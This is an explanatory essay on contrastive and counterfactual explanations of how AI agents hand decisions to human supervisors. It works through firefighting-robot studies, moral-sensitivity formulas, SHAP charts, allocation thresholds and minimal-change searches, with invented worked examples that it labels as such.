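# Contrastive explanations of AI allocations and their effects on understanding, trust and responsibility

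## Allocation by AI agents and the questions people ask about it

In a team of people and artificial intelligence (AI) agents, an agent sometimes assigns a decision or a task to itself or to a person. This assignment is an allocation. A contrastive explanation of an allocation explains why the agent chose this assignment rather than another. For example, suppose a robot searching a burning office building finds a critically injured victim. The robot can either decide whether to send in a firefighter or pass that decision to its human supervisor.

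Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, simulated this situation, basing it on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its own robot. Their agent first predicts the decision's moral sensitivity, a score from 0 to 6 for how much the decision affects people's welfare, rights or values. For the rescue decision, the score depends on how many minutes the building can burn before it collapses, whether the temperature exceeds a safety limit, and whether the victim is near the source of the fire. If the score is above an allocation threshold, the agent passes the decision to the person; otherwise it makes the decision itself.

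Suppose 40 minutes remain, the temperature is over the limit and the victim is far from the source. The researchers' formula then gives a score of 4.47. Their cautious agent, which has a threshold of 3.5, would hand the decision over, while their more autonomous agent, which has a threshold of 5.0, would keep it. A supervisor could reasonably ask either agent why it handed over or kept the decision.

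Allocating a decision differs from allocating a task. Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), begins with a fire on 13 May 2025 where the Limburg-Noord Fire Brigade in the Netherlands first used its remote-controlled robot. The robot put out flames where hazardous substances made it too dangerous for people to go. Verhagen expects firefighters to rely on more autonomous robots for such physical work, including carrying victims out, but advises against letting the robot decide which victims can be rescued, a decision that would stay with a person.

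A team of one person and one agent can allocate a single decision in only two ways, but it can divide ten tasks in 1,024 ways if each task goes to exactly one member. Tasks also depend on one another, because one member may have to wait for the other to finish and some tasks need both at once. So a person who objects to a division of tasks usually has to say which other division they have in mind.

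The arrangement in the firefighting case is called dynamic task allocation, although it mostly allocates decisions. During the work, the agent keeps some decisions and passes others to a person, case by case, and the person can override it. An override usually means that the person takes a decision back from the agent, though in the simulation of Verhagen and colleagues people could also return a decision that the agent had passed to them. They describe the person as "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who watches and steps in when necessary. A person "in the loop" would have to approve everything the agent does, and an agent with people "off the loop" would act without them. Having a person on the loop keeps people accountable for the most sensitive decisions without requiring them to make all the others. It works only if the supervisor can tell, often under time pressure, when to override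 an allocation, and explanations are meant to help with that judgement.

### Fact and foil

When someone asks "why this rather than that?", philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. AI researchers took the word "fact" from the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), which defends the view that we explain a phenomenon by giving its causes.

However, not every cause of an event explains why it happened rather than the foil. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, but not why it happened in India rather than in another country that also had a drought. The government's failure to build up food reserves might explain that. Both are causes of the same famine, but which one explains it depends on the foil.

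Lipton argues that the foil matters even when the fact rules it out. He rejects what he calls the exclusion model, on which explaining the fact is enough to explain why the foil did not occur. On that model, explaining why an agent made a decision would also explain why its supervisor did not make it. Suppose Johnson beats Christie and Williams in a race at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams run well but Christie does not. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams, even though Johnson's victory ruled out both of the others. On Lipton's own account, an explanation has to cite a cause that made the difference between fact and foil.

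The same point applies to the agent with the threshold of 5.0, which kept the rescue decision. The answer to "Why did you decide?" is likely to be long. The agent found a victim, its instructions call for a decision whenever it finds one, the score was 4.47, and nobody intervened. The answer to "Why did you decide rather than I?" is just that 4.47 is below 5.0, because the victim and the instructions would have been there whoever decided. The answer to "Why did you decide rather than wait?" is different again, perhaps that the building would stand for only another 40 minutes.

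A foil can be compatible with the fact. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Both men could have had it, and if only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains the contrast. A supervisor who asks an agent "why did you keep this decision when you passed me the last one?" is asking the same type of question, and the agent can answer by pointing to a difference between the two situations. Questions about a single situation are harder for Lipton's account, which he concedes works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. He also concedes that a fuller theory would need a way to handle several differences between fact and foil. Questions about an allocation often concern a single situation in which fact and foil differ in several ways.

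Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), perhaps the most important finding is that people ask contrastive questions, of the form "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an example of how much a stated foil can change. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the concepts in which programmers specify the behaviour of these agents. An agent wants coffee, fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked simply why it fetched the card, the agent returns six items:

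- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. If the person names no foil, Winikoff's method keeps every reason that bears on any alternative the agent could have chosen, so the answer gets longer again. This is a small problem for an allocation between one agent and one supervisor, because "why did you decide?" nearly always means "why you rather than me?" With a long list of tasks, the person could have many more alternatives in mind, and the agent has to guess which one.

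### Two ways to explain the alternative allocation

A request to explain the alternative allocation is ambiguous. It can mean "what would have had to be different for you to allocate this otherwise?" or "what would have happened if you had allocated it otherwise?". Return to the cautious agent, with its threshold of 3.5, which passed the rescue decision to its supervisor. In reply to the question about what would have had to be different, it could say:

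> "If the temperature had been below the safety limit, I would have made this decision myself."

The formula bears this out: a temperature below the limit lowers the score from 4.47 to 2.56. "Condition-based contrast" is a convenient label for explanations of this kind, which name the changes in the situation that would have produced a different allocation. In reply to the question about what would have happened, the same agent might say:

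> "If I had made this decision myself, I would have kept the firefighters outside, and the victim would probably have died."

Explanations like this can go by the name of consequence-based contrast, since they show what a different allocation or choice would have led to. (Both sentences are invented, and so is the victim's fate.)

The sentence about temperature shows a supervisor part of the agent's rule and lets the supervisor predict what the agent will do in the next room, but it doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. The sentence about the victim is relevant to whether the allocation was right, but it reveals almost nothing about how the agent arrived at it.

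Condition-based and consequence-based contrasts also run in opposite directions in time. Lipton separates forward counterfactuals, about how things would have been later if something earlier had been different, from backward ones, about how things would have been earlier if something later had been different. Backward ones are awkward because, for example, we can't tell what would have gone differently before the race if Johnson had not won it. A condition-based contrast works back from the allocation to the situation, and it has some of the same difficulty because more than one change to the situation would usually have been enough to change the allocation. With over an hour left before collapse, for instance, the cautious agent would have kept the decision whatever the temperature. The agent can at least check each possible change against its own rule. For a consequence-based contrast,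 it needs a forecast of the fire and of what the other party would have decided, and a rule for allocating decisions supplies neither.

"A different allocation or choice" covers two foils that are easy to confuse: a different decision-maker (the agent instead of the supervisor) and a different decision about whether to send a firefighter in or keep everyone out. An agent that describes what may happen under each option helps the supervisor choose, but it does not explain why the decision was allocated to the supervisor.

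Winikoff defines contrastive questions more narrowly. For him, a contrastive question asks why the agent did what it did rather than an alternative, while a hypothetical question about something it did not do is counterfactual. By this definition, "what would have happened if you had decided?" is not a contrastive question. The wider definition is still worth keeping for allocations, because a supervisor who asks "why you rather than me?" is quite often asking for a justification, and a justification includes what the other allocation would have led to.

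### Trust, reliance, responsibility and control

Trust in an AI agent can be a belief that it is competent and reliable (capacity trust) or that it is ethical and sincere (moral trust), and a person can hold one belief without the other. Verhagen adopts a definition in which trust is appropriate when it matches how trustworthy the agent actually is. Under this definition, an explanation succeeds if it lowers trust in a poor agent.

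Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output or leaving a decision to it. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Errors can be counted when the question is factual, but it is harder to judge an allocation wrong, and Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that no absolute ground truth exists for when sensitive decisions should go to people. They took 4.2 as the appropriate threshold because, in a survey, people's comfort with letting the agent decide turned negative at that score. That is a sensible benchmark, but it measures comfort, and people could be mistaken about when the agent should decide.

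Moral responsibility for an outcome requires some control over it and some knowledge of what is at stake. Philosophers call the knowledge requirement the epistemic condition, and it includes awareness of an action's probable consequences and moral significance. An explanation can help a person meet this condition. Responsibility can also be forward-looking, as a duty to see that things turn out well, which a supervisor has before anything goes wrong. Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, and is easier to measure.

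People have meaningful human control over an agent when they understand and can steer its behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. The usual account requires both "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking means that the agent's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge. Tracing means that at least one person who designs or works with the agent has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. Some philosophers would use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, because they think tracking confuses the reasons that actually move people with the reasons that should. Either way, as Verhagen points out, a button for overriding the agent is not enough, because people also need to understand what they are overriding.

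### Where the question comes from

The agents of Verhagen and colleagues gave local explanations, which each cover a single output. Some participants saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the sensitivity score. Others saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, and they took decisions back from the agent more often. The researchers' suggestions for future work include global explanations, which describe an agent's general rule for allocating, and contrastive explanations showing "what would have resulted in alternative allocations". Taken literally, the quoted phrase describes condition-based contrasts.

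The researchers had already collected something close to contrastive explanations from people, though the agents never gave their supervisors any. To build the formulas for moral sensitivity, they asked 54 participants to rate described situations and then say which changes in the features would have led to a different rating. For example, someone who had scored a situation below 2 had to say when it would have earned more than 4.

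Verhagen's dissertation, defended in April 2026, repeats the suggestion word for word in the chapter on the firefighting experiment but does not develop it. For future research, Verhagen recommends agents that adapt their explanations to the user and the context, and a comparison with teams in which people make all the allocations, but the concluding chapter does not return to contrastive explanations. The closest example in the dissertation is a robot that proposes where to search next and displays its three worst-rated destinations beside its three best, but this contrasts destinations rather than allocations. The only direct test of contrastive explanations for allocations is a small student experiment from 2024.

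In the dissertation's closing reflections, Verhagen favours leaving moral decisions to humans, with agents supplying explanations that help them decide well. Supervisors who always made the moral decisions would have little reason to ask why a particular one was allocated to them, but the division of the remaining work would still need explaining.

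## What a local explanation of an allocation says and leaves out

In the firefighting experiment, the local explanations were bar charts of feature contributions. What a supervisor can learn from such a chart depends on how the agents calculate the score and how they use it.

### From ratings to allocations

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) had first proposed a simpler arrangement, in which the robot would pass all moral decisions to a person and make all the others itself. They counted a decision as moral even if it affected other people only indirectly, so nearly every decision in an occupied burning building would be a moral one. The agents that Verhagen and colleagues later built use degrees of sensitivity instead, so somebody had to choose a cut-off.

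The researchers first asked expert firefighters which features mattered most for each of four decisions, and settled on four features per decision. The 54 survey participants then rated two versions of each decision, with different feature values. Eight ratings each would make 432, but the researchers ended up with 1,153 data points. The others probably came from the follow-up question about changes to the features. How long the fire had been burning turned out not to be a significant predictor, so the researchers dropped it. That left three features in each of four linear regression formulas, where a number with a condition in brackets counts only if the condition holds:

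| Decision | Moral sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | 0.37 + 3.74 (number of victims unknown), 4.63 (one victim) or 4.65 (several) + 0.002 × minutes until collapse + 0.39 (fire source not found) |
| Extinguish the fire first, or evacuate first | 2.20 + 0.31 × number of victims − 0.41 (smoke spreads at normal speed) or 2.22 (slowly) + 1.73 (fire source not found) |
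| Send in firefighters to find the fire source | 3.58 + 2.27 (unclear whether there are victims), 3.76 (one victim) or 3.26 (several) − 0.020 × minutes until collapse − 0.61 (temperature above the safety limit) or 1.48 (below it) |
| Send in a firefighter to rescue a victim | 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 (temperature below the safety limit) − 0.48 (victim close to the fire source) |

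These formulas summarise how people rated situations, not how dangerous the situations are. For instance, a victim close to the fire source makes the rescue decision slightly less sensitive. A temperature above the safety limit makes the rescue decision more sensitive, but the decision about finding the fire source is less sensitive when the temperature is above the limit than when it is close to it. Perhaps people found that decision easier when it was obviously too hot to send anyone in.

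The two agents' thresholds, 3.5 and 5.0, are about equally far from the 4.2 benchmark, which the researchers calculated with a regression on comfort ratings from −3 to +3 in the same survey. Because of the different thresholds, the cautious agent passed 70.62% of decisions to the participants, while the more autonomous agent passed on 18.58%.

Suppose an agent has to allocate a rescue decision with 50 minutes left until the building collapses, a temperature over the safety limit and a victim far from the fire source. The last two terms of the rescue formula don't apply, so the moral sensitivity M is

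M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 50 = 3.97.

At a score of 3.97, the cautious agent passes the decision to its supervisor because the score is above 3.5, while the more autonomous agent keeps it because the score is below 5.0. By the benchmark of 4.2, the more autonomous agent is right to keep this decision. Ten minutes later the score would be 4.47, and that agent would be wrong to keep the decision.

### How the chart divides up the score

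Verhagen and colleagues made their charts with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular method for dividing a model's prediction among its input features. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) describe the calculation in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. It starts with every feature at a default value, such as its average, then replaces the defaults with the actual values one at a time and records how much the prediction changes at each step. The change a feature produces can depend on which features were replaced before it, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders, or over a sample of them if there are many features. This average is the feature's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory.

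In the rescue formula the order makes no difference, because each feature has a term of its own. Replacing the average number of minutes with the actual number changes the score by the same amount whatever the temperature is. So the Shapley value of a feature in a linear formula is simply

contribution = coefficient × (actual value − average value).

Working this out for the rescue decision requires some averages. The ones used here are invented: 75 minutes until collapse, a temperature below the limit in half of all situations, and a victim close to the fire source in half of them. A condition that holds half the time has an average value of 0.5. The score for this average situation, which is the chart's baseline, is 6.47 − 3.75 − 0.955 − 0.24 = 1.525. The contributions are then as follows:

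| Feature | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes until collapse | −0.050 × (50 − 75) | +1.25 |
| Temperature over the limit | −1.91 × (0 − 0.5) | +0.955 |
| Victim far from the fire source | −0.48 × (0 − 0.5) | +0.24 |

Adding the three contributions to the baseline gives 3.97 again.

The bars in the experiment may have had different lengths, both because the averages here are invented and because Verhagen and colleagues cite a version of SHAP for features that depend on one another. Time and temperature were related in their simulation, where the temperature passed the safety limit when 50 minutes remained. If we know that 50 minutes are left, we know something about the temperature, so this version can attribute some of the temperature's effect to time. The contributions still add up to the difference between the score and the baseline.

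### What the chart does well

This chart shows a supervisor that the shortage of time contributed most to the score and the victim's position least. It describes the fire rather than the model, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues regard as the main strength of such explanations, because readers don't need to know the modelling method and developers can replace the model without replacing the type of explanation. The explanation doesn't have to be a chart. In *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, Pietroianu (2024) gave one group of participants the bar chart and another the same information as text.

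The chart can also help a supervisor catch mistakes. If a firefighter has just reported that the temperature has dropped, a bar for high temperature shows that the agent is using old information. The chart lists every feature in the formula, so the supervisor can also see what is missing. The rescue formula, for example, does not include how fast the smoke is spreading, and a supervisor who thinks this matters has a reason to take the decision back.

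This may be enough for some supervisors. Someone with a firm view of when people should decide can compare 3.97 with their own standard and judge whether to override the agent without knowing its threshold. But such a supervisor wants to know how sensitive the situation is, which is a different question from why the agent allocated the decision as it did.

### The same chart for opposite allocations

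The two agents use the same formula, so they would produce identical charts for this rescue, even though the cautious agent would ask the supervisor to decide and the other would announce that it will decide itself. The bars can't explain this difference, because they compare the situation with an average one, while the allocation depends on how the situation compares with the agent's threshold. In terms of fact and foil, the chart shows why the result is 3.97 rather than 1.525, but the supervisor wanted to know "why me rather than you?" The answer depends on 3.97 being 0.47 above the cautious agent's threshold and 1.03 below the other agent's.

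The average is also an unstable foil because it depends on which fires are included. If the average time until collapse were 40 minutes instead of 75, the baseline would rise to 3.275 and the contribution of time would change from +1.25 to −0.50. The same 50 minutes would then appear to make the decision less sensitive, although the score and both allocations would stay the same.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues make a general version of this argument. A system's decision depends on more than its prediction: a bank may lend to someone who is fairly likely to default if the interest rate is high enough. An explanation of the prediction can therefore give the wrong impression of the decision. In one of their examples, a system acts if its score is at least 1, and three features A, B and C, which all have the value 1, determine the score:

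score = A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C = 22.

If the default values are 0, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 6, 6 and 10. C has the largest value but doesn't affect the decision, because without C the score would be 2 and the system would still act. Similar cases can occur with the firefighting agents. With 10 minutes until collapse, a high temperature and a distant victim, the score is 5.97. The bar for temperature is as long as it was at 50 minutes, but the cautious agent would now hand over the decision at any temperature.

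One possible fix is to apply SHAP to the allocation instead of the score, counting 1 if the agent passes the decision on and 0 if the agent keeps it. With the same invented averages as defaults, the contributions for the cautious agent in the 50-minute case are 0.5 for time, 0.5 for temperature and 0 for the victim's distance. For the more autonomous agent they are all 0, so the two charts at least differ.

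Fernández-Loría and colleagues considered this repair and found it insufficient, because different decision rules can produce the same numbers. The cautious agent passes the decision on only because time and temperature together push the score above 3.5, so returning either to its average would change the allocation. If a third agent had a threshold of 2.4, either feature alone would push the score above it, so both would have to return to their averages before the allocation changed. The contributions would still be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The 0 is also misleading, because with a victim close to the fire source the score would have been 3.49 and the cautious agent would have kept the decision.

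Besides the chart, every message from the agents gave the allocation and the predicted moral sensitivity. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that used a version of the same simulation, quotes messages in which the agent adds that this score "is below" or "exceeds my allocation threshold". The agent doesn't give the threshold's value. A supervisor could narrow it down over time, because an agent that passes on a decision at 3.97 and keeps one at 3.2 must have a threshold between the two. But that is hard to do while managing a rescue, and only about half of the participants in the experiment of Verhagen and colleagues noticed any difference between the two agents. A line on the chart marking the threshold, at 3.5 or 5.0, would have been an easy improvement.

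Wu (2024) argues in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, the student experiment on contrastive explanations, that without context people find it difficult to tell whether the values in the chart are too high or too low, especially when they are numbers. The direction of a bar partly shows this, since +1.25 means that 50 minutes is short enough to raise the score above the baseline. But the supervisor still can't tell whether 50 minutes is short enough for the agent to hand over the decision.

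### Stating the rule

A global explanation that states the agent's rule could supply what is missing. At its simplest it would be one sentence, such as "I pass a decision to you when its moral sensitivity is above 3.5." For the rescue decision, the formula and the thresholds make it possible to write out the entire rule. The table gives the number of minutes until collapse below which each agent passes the decision on:

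| Temperature | Victim | Cautious agent (3.5) | More autonomous agent (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | Far from the fire source | 59.4 | 29.4 |
| Over the limit | Close to the fire source | 49.8 | 19.8 |
| Below the limit | Far from the fire source | 21.2 | Never |
| Below the limit | Close to the fire source | 11.6 | Never |

The case with 50 minutes belongs in the first row. Fifty is between 29.4 and 59.4, so one agent hands over the decision and the other keeps it. The supervisor can also use the table to predict what the agent will do when it finds the next victim. The table shows that the more autonomous agent never hands over a rescue decision if the temperature is below the limit, even a minute before the building collapses. A supervisor could easily miss this in a series of charts. A fire brigade that objected to this behaviour could lower the threshold before deploying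 the robot.

For her global explanations, Pandeva instead entered all the possible feature values into the formulas and calculated how often the score came out above or below the threshold. From one of the resulting messages, the supervisor learns that, with a small distance and a high temperature, the sensitivity is below the threshold "in 76.92% of cases". But once the distance and the temperature are fixed, only the time until collapse can change the allocation. The percentage therefore leaves out a sharp cut-off, which the agent could have given as a number of minutes. It also gives equal weight to every value Pandeva tried, however often that value occurs in a fire.

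To explain why the agent is handing over a rescue decision, another message states that the score is above the threshold in 30.77% of similar situations. If anything, this suggests that the agent would normally have kept the decision. The format works better for the choice between extinguishing and evacuating. With one victim and fast-spreading smoke, the score is always below the threshold if the agent has found the fire source and always above it if it hasn't. This message mentions every feature in the formula, so it effectively states the rule. Pandeva found no significant effects of her global explanations, but many of them gave a frequency instead of a rule, so this is weak evidence about whether stating the rule would help.

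Global explanations also have drawbacks that local ones avoid. The rescue table is exact only because the formula is short and the researchers chose the thresholds themselves. Developers often have to approximate a more complicated model with simpler rules, which may be wrong about the case the supervisor is asking about. Even the firefighting agents would need a separate table for each of the four decisions, and supervisors would have to learn the tables before the fire or look them up during it. Verhagen and colleagues warned in their earlier paper that too much information can reduce people's awareness of the situation. They also considered explanations especially important when the robot keeps a decision, because the person may then need to step in. A supervisor in that position has little time to find the right row of a table, and a chart with the threshold marked would be quicker to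 read.

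## Computing what would have changed the allocation

When a supervisor asks why the agent handed over a rescue decision, the agent may only need to name one change to the situation that would have led it to keep the decision, rather than explain its whole rule. It finds this condition-based contrast by varying the features of the situation and reapplying its rule until it reaches the opposite allocation.

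### The problem in symbols

Let x be the situation. For a rescue decision, x consists of the minutes until collapse, the temperature and the victim's distance from the fire source. M(x) is the moral sensitivity of that situation, θ is the agent's allocation threshold, and a(x) is the allocation:

a(x) = person if M(x) > θ

a(x) = agent if M(x) ≤ θ

The agent needs another situation, x′, that has the opposite allocation. Usually there are many, so the developer also has to supply a set F of situations that count as possible, and a cost c(x, x′), a number that grows as x′ differs more from x. The problem is then to

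minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in F, subject to a(x′) ≠ a(x).

A condition-based contrast names the differences between x and the x′ that solves this problem. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines contrastive explanation in much the same way for any model with two possible outputs, except that it searches every combination of feature values, including impossible ones.

### Trying single changes, then pairs

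The robot in Wu's thesis solved the problem with a breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away from the starting point before anything two steps away. (Wu calls the values of the features "allocations", so the "alternative allocations" in the thesis are changed circumstances, not a different decision-maker.) The thesis does not list the steps, but for a rescue decision they would be:

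1. Calculate the score and note the current allocation.
2. Change one feature at a time, trying each of its other values and recalculating the score.
3. If no single change reverses the allocation, change two features at once, and then all three.
4. Stop at the first set of changes that yields the opposite allocation.

Wu's poster, *Contrastive explanations for firefighting robots*, describes the result as "the minimal changes needed to reach the contrastive decision". In a search like this one, "minimal" means changing as few features as possible. The search also takes little computation. The simulated building starts with 150 minutes until collapse, so counting in whole minutes gives 151 × 2 × 2 = 604 possible rescue situations, and only 152 of them differ from the current one in a single feature. Ten features with ten values each would give ten billion situations, although the search would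 often stop long before trying them all.

Wu's robot added the altered values to its bar chart but did not show what it would have decided with them. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) distinguishes a counterfactual, which is the changed data point, from a counterfactual explanation, which is a plain sentence about the change. By this distinction, Wu's participants got a counterfactual and had to work out the explanation themselves. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) instead pairs every changed condition with what the robot would have done. In its example, a robot explains that it ended a task because the user's frustration was at 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower.

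Wu suggests adding the robot's alternative decision in future work, but warns that supervisors would have more to read under time pressure and that the robot's decision could sway their own. The second warning applies only if "decision" means what the robot would have chosen, as in "I would have kept the firefighters outside". An agent could leave that out and safely say "I would have decided this myself", which doesn't reveal whether it would have sent in a firefighter.

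### What reverses the allocation at 3.97

Take the earlier case again, with 50 minutes until collapse, a temperature over the limit and a victim far from the fire source. These are the single changes that matter:

| Change | New score | Cautious agent (3.5) | More autonomous agent (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | Passes it on | Keeps it |
| Victim close to the fire source | 3.49 | **Keeps it** | Keeps it |
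| Temperature below the limit | 2.06 | **Keeps it** | Keeps it |
| 60 minutes left | 3.47 | **Keeps it** | Keeps it |
| 29 minutes left | 5.02 | Passes it on | **Passes it on** |

The formula gives the required change in time without a search. Dividing (θ − M) by the time coefficient, −0.050, gives the number of minutes to add, which is 9.4 for the cautious agent and −20.6 for the other.

Three different changes would have led the cautious agent to keep the decision. Only a shortage of time would have led the more autonomous agent to hand it over, because the temperature and distance already have the values that make a rescue most sensitive. The two agents therefore give different explanations, even though their bar charts are identical. The cautious agent could say "If the victim had been close to the fire source, I would have made this decision myself", and the more autonomous agent could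 say "If only 29 minutes had been left, I would have passed this decision to you."

The victim's distance has the shortest bar in the chart, at +0.24, yet changing it alone would reverse the cautious agent's allocation. The bar shows the effect relative to the average situation, which is only half of the coefficient of 0.48. Changing the distance moves the score by the full 0.48, just enough to close the gap of 0.47 between the score and the threshold. A supervisor who judged from the chart would probably have dismissed distance as irrelevant.

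### Several correct answers

All three answers for the cautious agent are true and involve one feature each, so a search that counts features ranks them equally. If the search stops at the first success, its answer depends on the order in which the programmer listed the features. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution, which is to define the cost function so that a single answer remains.

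But the answer depends on how the cost of a change is defined. If the cost is the size of the change relative to the feature's range, time has the lowest cost, because it has to change by only ten minutes out of 150, while the other two features have to go from one extreme to the other. If the cost is the change in the score, distance has the lowest at 0.48, narrowly below time at 0.50. If the cost is lowest for changes that somebody could bring about, the answer is temperature, because firefighters can cool a building. Each of the three is the smallest change on some reasonable measure. Whoever writes the cost function therefore chooses which part of the rule supervisors hear about, and should probably tell them so.

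An alternative is to give several counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists both minimality and diversity, which favours distinct counterfactuals for the same case, as properties that researchers have asked for. Three short sentences could be enough to present the alternatives for a rescue decision, but not for a system with 30 features.

Another option is to let people choose the change. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) sketch a "multi-shot" approach that lets people who want to contest an algorithm's decision test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. A supervisor could use this to ask what would have happened if the smoke had been spreading quickly, and would learn that the smoke's speed makes no difference to a rescue decision. The breadth-first search can't show this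 because it only varies features already in the formula.

Sometimes a single change covers many cases. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* notes that such global counterfactuals have received far less attention than local ones. The more autonomous agent never hands over a rescue decision when the temperature is below the limit, so it could give its supervisor one explanation for every rescue decision it hands over: "Whenever I pass you a rescue decision, I would have kept it if the temperature had been below the limit."

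### Impossible changes and trivial ones

The answer "if 60 minutes had been left" treats time and temperature as independent, so that one can change while the other stays put. But because the temperature passes the limit at 50 minutes, the simulation never produces a fire with 60 minutes left and a temperature over the limit. If the agent had found the victim when 51 minutes remained, the temperature would still have been within the limit, the score would have been 2.01, and the cautious agent would have kept the decision. The correct answer to "how much earlier?" is therefore one minute, not ten. (A simulated minute lasted six seconds.)

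The time left can also only decrease. If F excludes situations with more time than the current one, a single change may not be enough. With 15 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, the score is 5.72. A lower temperature reduces it to 3.81 and a closer victim to 5.24, both still too high for the cautious agent, but the two changes together reduce it to 3.33, which is low enough. With 10 minutes left, both changes together give 3.58, which is too high. No possible change would then have led the agent to keep the decision, and it should tell the supervisor so.

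For explanations of allocations, F should exclude situations that cannot occur, but not those that are merely outside anyone's control. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which explains the behaviour of smart environments, excludes more. It first discards every change that the user cannot make, such as a change in the weather, and then ranks the remaining candidates on several criteria. This makes sense for users who want the system to behave differently next time, and for people who want a bank to approve their next loan application. But a supervisor of a firefighting robot who wants the decision back can override the agent without changing the fire. The supervisor needs to understand how the agent allocates decisions. The sentence about the victim's distance helps with that even though nobody can move the fire source, because the next victim may well be close to it.

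Changes that people can make are complicated by the time they take. In the simulation, the temperature dropped again only if the agents had put out more than 80% of the fires with 25 minutes left. By then, the elapsed time would have added 1.25 to the score of any rescue decision still open from the 50-minute mark. The total would be 3.31, so the cautious agent would narrowly keep the decision.

A situation close to the threshold causes the opposite difficulty, since almost any change is enough to alter the allocation. With 59 minutes left, the score is 3.52, and the smallest change is one minute. "If 60 minutes had been left instead of 59, I would have decided" is true, but it would not help a supervisor. The answers are also unstable. The sentence about the victim's distance is true with 50 minutes left but false with 49, when a closer victim would lower the score only to 3.54. Differences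 of a few hundredths mean little in a score that comes from survey ratings, so in these cases it would be better for the agent to add that the decision was close.

### Classifiers that pass uncertain cases to people

The firefighting agents hand over decisions that are morally sensitive. Many other systems hand over cases that they are unsure about. A classifier with a "reject option" calculates its certainty r(x) for each case and, if r(x) is below a threshold θ, gives no answer and can pass the case to a person. A mail filter might do this with a message that could be phishing. Artelt and colleagues, who believed that nobody had explained such rejections before, proposed counterfactual explanations for them. Their problem is to

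minimise ‖x − x′‖₁, subject to r(x′) ≥ θ.

This is the same problem as before, with certainty in place of moral sensitivity. The inequality is reversed because the classifier hands over cases with a low score rather than a high one. The size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in all the features, and minimizing it tends to leave most features unchanged. There is no set F, so the solution may be a case that could never occur.

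The features in such systems are often continuous, like blood values, and a search can't try every value. Artelt and colleagues worked with classifiers that store a few typical examples, called prototypes, and give each new case the label of the nearest one. One of their measures of certainty is

r(x) = (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊),

where d₊ is the distance from the case to the nearest prototype and d₋ the distance to the nearest prototype with a different label. If the two are equally near, the certainty is 0. The algorithm takes one prototype at a time, solves an optimisation problem of a type that computers can handle efficiently, and keeps the smallest change it finds. For certainty based on class probabilities the problem is harder, and the researchers offer an approximation. The change it finds does make the classifier answer, but a smaller change might have done so too.

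*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) presents a second method, which works for any classifier. It generates cases similar to the rejected one, records which of them the classifier also rejects, fits a small decision tree to the results and computes the counterfactual from the tree. The researchers tested the method with three types of classifier on four data sets, mostly medical. The counterfactuals changed about one feature on average.

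They then checked whether the explanations included the right features. They added random noise to 30% of the features and selected the cases that the classifier rejected because of the noise. The counterfactuals included between 4% and 50% of the noisy features, depending on the data set and the classifier. Lists of feature importance included more of them in all 12 combinations, between 18% and 58%. This is partly because a counterfactual gives the smallest change needed, so if changing one feature is enough, it leaves out the others. "If the victim had been close to the fire source" likewise leaves out the time and the temperature, which have the longest bars in the chart. A reader who wants to know everything that pushed a case over the threshold needs the chart as well.

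The decision tree is also only an approximation of the classifier. In the worst combination, it matched the classifier on only 31% of the rejected cases. Developers using this method should therefore run the changed case through the real classifier before showing it to anyone. The firefighting agents don't have this problem because their search uses the actual formula.

*Even if* (2022) instead explains rejections with semifactuals, which describe a change that would not have made a difference. The more autonomous agent could say, "Even if only 30 minutes had been left, I would have kept this decision", since the score would then have been 4.97. When the score is far from the threshold, this is quite informative because it shows the supervisor how much worse the situation could have become without triggering a handover.

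### When the threshold or the person is what would have to change

In "learning to defer", developers train a model to choose which cases it answers and which it leaves to a person. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) defines this approach by its allocation of authority over the final decision, since the model abstains from some cases and decides the rest without the person. The person therefore has less control than a firefighting supervisor, who can override the agent.

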